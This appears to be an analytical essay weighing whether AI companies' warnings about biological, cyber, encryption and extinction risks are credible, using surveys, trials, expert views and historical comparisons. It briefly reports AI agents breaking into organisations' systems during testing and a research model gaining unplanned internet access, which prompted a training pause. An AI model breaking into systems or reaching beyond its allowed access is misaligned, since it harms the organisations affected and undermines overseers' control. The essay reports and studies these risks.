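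Other results from the trial leaned towards a modest benefit from AI. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

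AI helped novices much more with work on a computer, so being able to answer questions about a procedure is evidently very different from being able to carry it out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of odds, so it is somewhat larger than the increase in accuracy. AI made no clear difference on the long-form virology test.

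The trial is weak evidence about later models. The leading models of December 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warned that newer tools built for biology already made fewer errors with DNA sequences, and they cautioned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested novices, so they could not show how much AI would help a trained biologist. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

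One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. A critic could say the companies wanted a reassuring result so they could sell their models, or an alarming one to support their warnings. The design limited the influence of either motive because the researchers registered their main measure in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group had produced them.

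Anthropic had said that it could not rule out substantial help to novices, and this trial could not rule it out either, so the danger remains unresolved. The effect in a laboratory was probably modest for novices using mid-2025 models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The programme, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million of free use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", meaning finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them.

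The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) soon presented a technology insider's view that Anthropic's warnings were hype meant to help it corner the market. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an expert who said the report "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. But Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, added that AI does not need to match general human intelligence to cause harm.

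*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argued that only seven of the 244 pages in Anthropic's report on Mythos supported the claim that the model was too dangerous to release, and that those seven gave no baseline for comparison. A list of flaws that Mythos found does not show a leap in ability unless we also know how many an older model would have found.

Epoch AI, an independent research group, compared how well AI models exploit software flaws. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure that skill, into one index and plotted the scores of successive models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch found that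 many of the comparisons supporting this argument used an early version of Mythos, or tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 major organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they reported 262% more. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Curl, a widely used piece of software, was a harder test because people had already searched it thoroughly with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

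Epoch relied partly on scores that Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their own models, but the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models", with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. However, Quinn, a technology journalist, reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

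Anthropic was therefore right that the model was a leap in exploiting flaws, and a reader who dismissed the whole announcement as hype would have missed a real advance. It is still unclear whether the model was also a leap in finding flaws, and how much damage it could have done. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on that question, although he had made a video warning about the model days after the announcement. The potential damage is harder to judge because Anthropic restricted access, so attackers did not have the model while companies were making repairs.

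Later in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into real organisations' systems while companies were testing the agents. Outside investigators confirmed parts of what happened. These break-ins are better evidence of danger than a company's description of its product, because they harmed the developers' reputations and other people could see the intrusions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted, against its own interest, that it could have reacted sooner to prevent one of them. But a break-in at one company during a test does not show how often criminals could do the same.

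### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for attackers to solve. Governments are gradually replacing some of today's methods with "post-quantum" ones, which should also withstand future quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two results researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. One was an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other was an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic said neither result affected any system in use.

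In late November rumours spread that AI had broken encryption altogether. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of independent cryptographers, assessed the attack. The group found no practical break, because the attack would need more computation than known attacks. Knodel criticised the AI industry's hype but thought the review had worked as it should.

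The next day, Paul Walsh (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything* that fear of AI raises the companies' share prices and helps them get favourable regulation. He said he lacked the expertise to assess advanced cryptography but could tell theoretical research from a real attack.

Walsh was right that the paper broke nothing. But by his own account, Anthropic itself had said the paper had no practical consequences for today's security, so he refuted only the rumours. He also blamed the company for those rumours without showing that it had started them.

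On 2 December, the day after his post, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The discoveries were separate from the paper Walsh had attacked, so they do not prove him wrong about it. However, they showed that it was wrong to conclude from the paper's weakness that AI posed no threat to current encryption.

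Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then backed the American announcement. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

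Neither agency sells AI models, so the warning passes a basic version of the removal test. But the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say whether his staff had tested it themselves. If they had only read the American assessment, their agreement would be weaker evidence than a separate test. Whitehouse also insisted that organisations meet the NCSC's deadlines for changing their encryption, so the news helped the agency promote its own policy, though it had little to gain financially.

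On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies added that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an official who told people not to hoard food. By then Bitcoin had plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies had soared.

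OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to sound both alarming and calm. As Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) explained, both were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. A discovery that is impressive but not dangerous serves both purposes, which is a reason to want outside confirmation of the companies' reassurances as much as of their warnings.

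Both companies also moved up their switch to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. Switching takes money and effort, so the earlier date is some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, though they would have had to switch eventually. Their self-interest is clearer in their policy argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That may be true, but a company that did not want limits on its research would also say it.

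Only a small group of people can check the discovery itself. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, explained in July that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof may need experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. In December the companies withheld their methods, which is sensible if the weakness is real but would also make an exaggerated claim hard to expose. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the government have said which standards are affected, or whether the discoveries break them or merely weaken the assumptions behind them.

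| Warning | Danger | Size | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could misuse GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive text (2019) | Right that they could | Smaller than OpenAI feared | OpenAI, with university partners |
| Models might significantly help novices make biological weapons (2025) | Unresolved | Probably modest for mid-2025 models in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues, with some industry funding |
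| Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking skill (April 2026) | Right on exploiting flaws, unresolved on finding them | About seven months ahead of trend on exploiting flaws, practical damage unresolved | Epoch AI, the AI Security Institute and software maintainers |
| Some encryption now in use has new weaknesses (December 2026) | Right, according to two governments | Unresolved | American and British agencies, in secret |

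### Whether repeated warnings lose their credibility

In July 2026 the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued that warnings had lost their credibility through repetition. His argument is better than pointing to a company's profits because it is based on a track record.

A listener can calculate how much a false alarm should lower a company's credibility. Suppose the listener thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. A careful company would raise an alarm over 10% of harmless products, and an alarmist one over 60%. Either kind would warn about 90% of dangerous products. The listener initially gives any new product a 20% chance of being dangerous.

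| False alarms so far | Chance that the company is alarmist | Belief in the danger after a new warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 39% |
| One | 86% | 30% |
| Two | 97% | 28% |

The first false alarm causes most of the drop in the listener's belief. After many more, the belief would settle at 27%, the level warranted when a company known to be alarmist issues a warning. That is still above the 20% the listener started with, so even a long run of false alarms does not justify treating a warning as evidence against the risk.

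The record must also consist of real false alarms by the same speaker. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, so it is fair to count that warning against the people behind the Mythos one. It is less fair to count the November rumours against Anthropic without evidence that it spread them. The biological warning is not a known false alarm, and the Mythos warning was at least partly true. The GPT-2 warning is therefore the clearest exaggeration, and OpenAI expressed doubt about its decision at the time. None of these warnings was about human extinction, so they are weak evidence about how reliable the same companies are on that subject.

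A listener who has stopped trusting the companies can still apply the removal test. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies wrote that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Many of these companies sell AI or computing services. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, has no model to sell, and its *Cyber chief* also warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Both warnings gave a timeframe, so people will be able to check them against the attacks that occur.

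## AI catastrophe warnings that cannot yet be checked

Some AI warnings will never be tested against the outcome. If somebody predicts that AI will kill everyone and it does, nobody will be left to score the prediction. Any list of past extinction warnings therefore contains only ones that have not come true, however serious the danger was. If governments take precautions and everyone survives, that is only weak evidence against the warning, because the precautions may have prevented the catastrophe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Readers have to judge this estimate before anyone knows the outcome.

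These warnings dominated the news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives. He said the industry had not grasped the stakes of its race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, said most of his colleagues agreed and gave a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade (Matt Stoller, *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, 2026). Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

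Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for regulation and for independent tests of powerful models before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

### What the critics allege

One accusation is that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that investors have put enormous sums into a technology with an unproven business model. Its makers therefore need people to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful, and saying it could end civilisation makes it sound that way. Coxon had insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be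 "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intends, though he accepts that the risk may be real.

The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), doubts that danger helps to sell a product. He imagines a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave that will paralyse the customer's family and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. A pitch that repels households might still attract investors, so both writers could be right about different audiences. But Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including empowerment and efficiency, which the companies evidently prefer to extinction risk when they pay for advertising.

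A second accusation is that the companies warn of catastrophe to draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Nicolas Kayser-Bril makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that examines automated decision-making. He writes that official documents on AI risk used to discuss harms such as discrimination and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI law, the president of the European Commission repeated the companies' extinction warning and then praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press in 2026, pointing out that armies already use AI to kill people.

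Kayser-Bril shows that officials' attention shifted, but not that the companies' warnings caused the shift. AI models also improved a great deal in those years, which gave officials an independent reason to worry about more powerful ones. Even if he is right about the effect on politics, the warnings could still be true, because a real future danger can also distract people from present ones.

Other critics suspect that AI companies want rules that suit them. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open models, which anyone can download. He adds that some people hope to sell compliance services. Ng, who teaches AI and invests in it, has his own reasons to oppose regulation. But he writes that motives are hard to guess and that he prefers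 to debate a policy's effects.

Stoller, who writes about monopolies, objects that the companies are asking to set their own rules just as they prepare to go public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks they can gain an advantage even without new laws. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) quotes him describing them as building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and chipmakers.

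The remaining accusation is that AI companies' warnings are insincere. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares the companies to a hypothetical Ford that publishes a slick report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, then says it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that a company that believed its own warnings would have to stop building at once and try to stop everyone else, and that a company that doesn't believe them is frightening millions of people to enrich its shareholders.

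This leaves out companies that believe the warnings but think that stopping on their own would achieve nothing. Smith considers this their main reason for continuing, since each expects that if it stopped, Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party would build superintelligence first. That reason makes continued building weaker evidence of insincerity, though it may also be a convenient excuse. Suppose a company that believed its warnings would keep building 70% of the time, and one that didn't would always keep building. Someone who was 50% sure that a company was sincere should still be about 41% sure after seeing it keep building. A company that acts against its own warning can also be right, just as a parent who smokes can be right to tell a child not to.

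### Researchers outside the companies

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks these accusations are easy to refute. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those inside them, which is a version of the removal test. His main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on a survey conducted in 2024. It describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues, and most were academics. Over half put at least a 10% probability on AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because this wording includes disempowerment, someone who expected humanity to survive but lose control of its future could also give a high number. The survey also found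 that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

Grace explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 survey, which was very similar. Her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents were paid, and they were randomly given different versions of some questions so that the team could check whether the wording changed the answers. AI Impacts counted 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

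In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the basic extinction question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the question's wording. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

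The response rate was 15%, so the people who answered could be unusually worried. A self-selected group can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event about AI risk began, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%.

In a comment on a reposted AI Impacts article, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worked out how much this could matter. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, a reported share of 40% would mean a true share of about 20%. He thought so large an effect was implausible. The same correction can be applied to the 2024 result by dividing the odds:

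true odds = reported odds ÷ how many times likelier worried researchers were to answer

A reported share of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Dividing those odds by three gives 1 to 3, so a quarter of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more.

In Grace's 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners did not produce the result. But the figure proves little, because many of the people behind it had barely considered the question. Their opinion is worth having because they know how AI systems work, but they were not reporting research into extinction.

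### Motives outside the companies

Researchers outside companies can have other motives. Nonprofit groups that study AI risk need donors who believe the risk is real, and their staff build careers on studying it. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and time to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaints that this focus distracts from existing harms and that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea.

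Grace replies that she has little incentive to please her funders because money for this kind of survey has been easy to find. This is not very reassuring, since that may be because funders like the results. More usefully, AI Impacts publishes its questions and the code for a reanalysis of the 2023 data, so a suspicious reader can look for bias.

Shared networks are a harder problem. If many people at the same few organisations learned to worry from the same few writers, their agreement adds little evidence, as with the followers of Goldman's guru. A strict removal test would exclude all of them. It would keep most of the survey's respondents, since only 10.3% of those in 2023 said they had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. It would also keep Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their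 work on modern AI. Bengio said in 2023 that AI could have a catastrophic impact.

Alexander also cites people who left the companies. Hinton quit Google in 2023 and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which was true of Hinton only after he resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too.

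People rarely sacrifice that much for a belief they do not hold, so these resignations are good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence that the belief is correct. Former employees learned about AI alongside the colleagues they left, and Kokotajlo and Christiano both went on to found nonprofits concerned with AI risk. Alexander is also connected to Kokotajlo, with whom he wrote a well-known scenario about AI.

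The technology writer Karl Bode, in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), dismissed Coxon and other young researchers as "overpaid young gentlemen from IT" and stressed that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. But Coxon had spent three years on this work at the two companies. Bode also argued that software is not about to gain human awareness. That does not answer Coxon's warning about self-improving superintelligence, which could be dangerous without being aware.

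### Forecasts of superintelligence

The removal test gives less support to what company leaders say about timing. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of their experts' forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts still expected a great deal from AI, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that by 2040 it would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics.

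In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Experts and professional forecasters had expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that anything the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months. Todd is not neutral, because he co-founded an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, but readers can check dated forecasts against events. His result is a reason to discount the leaders' timetable modestly. It does not show that they are right about extinction, because predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting whether people will lose control of it.

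Independent experts also expect other kinds of serious harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks in late 2025. They thought 18 of them had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than it cost to repair the year 2000 bug, so these estimates are little evidence about the risk of extinction.

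### What the founders said before they had companies

Amodei and Altman both discussed the danger of AI before they had any AI to sell, which is evidence against the claim that the companies invented the danger to make money. Alexander shows that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, in a 62-page recorded debate about strategy, when he did not work in the technology industry. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Kayser-Bril suggests that executives saw the power of the extinction story in the spring of 2023, which is much too late to explain either man's earlier statements.

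Parts of the proposed remedy are old too. In a 2017 podcast interview, Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. An adviser he hired that year suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. So he did not invent the idea of a coordinated slowdown to help a 2026 stock offering, although a leading company could already have benefited from such a coalition in 2017.

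By the timing test, Amodei did not invent the worry for his company's sake, but people can also profit from what they sincerely believe. Bemer, for example, made a much stronger claim about the year 2000 bug once he had a repair to sell. Similarly, a 2013 debate cannot show that Amodei's claims about 2026 models are accurate. Alexander is right that the founders did not make up the danger for their companies' sake, but he goes too far in calling every version of the accusation "clearly false", because Serazio's version requires only that the warnings be useful to the companies.

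Altman's record fits the accusation better. In June 2015, while helping to found OpenAI, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. By November 2023 he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in September 2024 he published an essay on AI's future that did not mention extinction. In September 2026 he was warning again. A reader of the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that Altman had raised the alarm to win support for OpenAI, then played down the risk once that became more profitable. Lovely agreed this was possible but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

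Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress fits poorly with the theory that AI leaders use the fear of extinction to obtain favourable laws. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a web page that accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, notes that he listed dangers such as disinformation and left out extinction. If that was his strategy, he passed up an obvious opportunity to use it. The book's writers had told him before OpenAI existed that starting it seemed foolish, so they have no reason to protect him.

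### What the warnings cost

Warnings would be stronger evidence if they hurt the companies that made them. The September warnings could have frightened customers and investors, and they invited regulation. Altman said that month that an OpenAI stock offering would be "ill-advised" for now, which delayed a large financial gain, though he may have had other reasons.

OpenAI also told the Associated Press that it had paused training of its most advanced models. A pause loses time to competitors, but OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped after a research model gained limited internet access. Losing control of a model in its own laboratory gave OpenAI reasons to stop that had nothing to do with persuading the public.

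Anthropic's warnings did not prevent it from raising money. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company had sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. Critics who expected that Anthropic could issue such warnings and still hold a successful offering were right, but the sale does not show that the warnings helped. Investors may have bought the shares because of Anthropic's revenue and ignored the talk of extinction, and nobody can observe what they would have paid without it.

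A company also gives up less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. If the limits bind competitors, a leading company can spend less on the race without losing its place. The September calls are therefore only weak examples of statements against interest. Coxon's resignation is a much stronger example. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives usually tone down their fears for the press.

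Doubts about the companies make little difference to an estimate of the danger. If a company's warning is as informative as the rival manufacturer's warning about a solvent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a reader who starts from the 5% median in the 2023 survey would raise that estimate to about 7%. A reader who gives the companies no weight would stay at 5%. Most of the disagreement is about whether 5% is a sensible starting estimate.

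### Executives who say there is nothing to fear

In The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024, Lovely tested the claim that warnings of human extinction from AI are hype by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said on the subject. He reasoned that if such warnings served the industry, these leaders should have been among the people promoting them most eagerly. Musk was the only current leader he found who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence.

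The rest mostly played the danger down or avoided the subject. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, so its investors evidently did not need its chief executive to warn of catastrophe.

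Lovely's evidence is strong against the idea that the whole industry is running a scare campaign. It is weaker against the charge that OpenAI and Anthropic use fear to raise money, because both companies gave warnings and needed to look important to outside investors in a way that Amazon and Nvidia did not.

People who play down the risk have motives that are just as easy to find. According to a book that Lovely cites, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm. LeCun, who is not worried about extinction, runs a $3 billion AI company. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, blames the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump himself presides over an economy that depends heavily on AI investment.

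Huang would probably call AI harmless whether or not it was, much as tobacco-funded reviewers did with passive smoking, so his opinion deserves about as little weight as theirs. Believing the opposite of what each interested party says would again lead to a contradiction, because Amodei and Huang take opposite sides. Anyone who disagrees with LeCun's technical arguments, or with Bengio's, still has to answer them.

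### Whether an industry has done this before

Kayser-Bril calls the AI companies' strategy "radically new". Tobacco firms responded to evidence of harm by demanding more research, and he writes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He is right that companies usually reassure people about what they sell. But Smith points out that some scientists who invented nuclear technology and recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) feared their work could wipe out humanity and pressed for regulation. DuPont also eventually backed limits on CFCs, which it made, when it expected to profit from the replacements.

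| Past case | Similar to the AI companies | Different from the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Edison on alternating current | Warned of a danger and proposed a law that would have hurt his rivals | Said his own system was safe |
| DuPont on CFCs, 1986–88 | Backed limits on its own product that would also bind its rivals, and kept making it | Independent scientists had measured the damage |
| Consultants on the year 2000 bug | Warned of collapse and sold protection against it | The fault was in their customers' old software, and anyone could test for it by changing a clock |
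| Exxon on climate change | Its staff forecast a danger from a product it kept selling | Disputed the forecasts in public |
| Scientists on recombinant DNA | Warned about a technique they had invented | Worked mostly at universities and had no product to sell |

The closest historical match is DuPont between September 1986 and March 1988. Critics were right that the company had a profit motive, but CFCs were also destroying ozone.

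The comparison with CFCs fails because scientists could measure what CFCs did to ozone. For AI, the removal test leaves surveys, arguments and some alarming incidents, none of which measures the chance of extinction. DuPont also planned to replace CFCs with something less harmful to ozone, while the AI companies intend to keep building more powerful versions of the product they warn about.

One of Newport's readers preferred to compare AI companies with fossil fuel companies, which knew that their business posed grave risks and carried on. The comparison fits AI companies' continued development well and answers Newport's claim that a company that believed in the danger would stop. It does not fit their public statements, since Exxon's chief executive called climate projections unproven, while Amodei writes essays about catastrophe.

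### The danger and the proposed rules

Whether AI could cause human extinction is unresolved. Some people with no stake in AI companies believe it could, and some company founders believed it before they had anything to sell. The size of the risk is much less certain. According to Smith, Altman once put the chance of extinction at 2%, while Amodei has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which includes outcomes short of extinction. The median researcher's answer in 2023 was between these, at 5%, but it is still a guess, even if many people agree with it.

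The rules the companies propose need a separate judgement, because someone could accept a 10% chance of extinction and still oppose all of them. Support for a slowdown extends well beyond the companies' executives. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The idea is therefore hard to dismiss as a corporate invention, though a slowdown can take many forms.

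Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its design. A limit that applies only to the most powerful models restricts the leaders first and gives smaller firms time to catch up. A safety licence that costs every developer $10 million favours the leaders, because it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a $10 billion-a-year company but might take everything a start-up had. Ng's objection is much stronger against the licence than against the limit.

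The companies' responses to specific bills are also more informative than their general support for regulation. Lovely records that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements on AI developers. Their opposition counts against the theory that the industry wants regulation of any kind to keep competitors out. It fits Stoller's complaint better, since companies that want to write their own rules would oppose rules written by others.

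Independent testing before release is easier to defend than most of the proposals because it would produce evidence that does not depend on the companies' word. But when the Bureau of Mines tested leaded gasoline, the additive's maker had the right to approve draft reports. If AI developers can choose their testers and block the results, the public will again have to rely on the seller's word.
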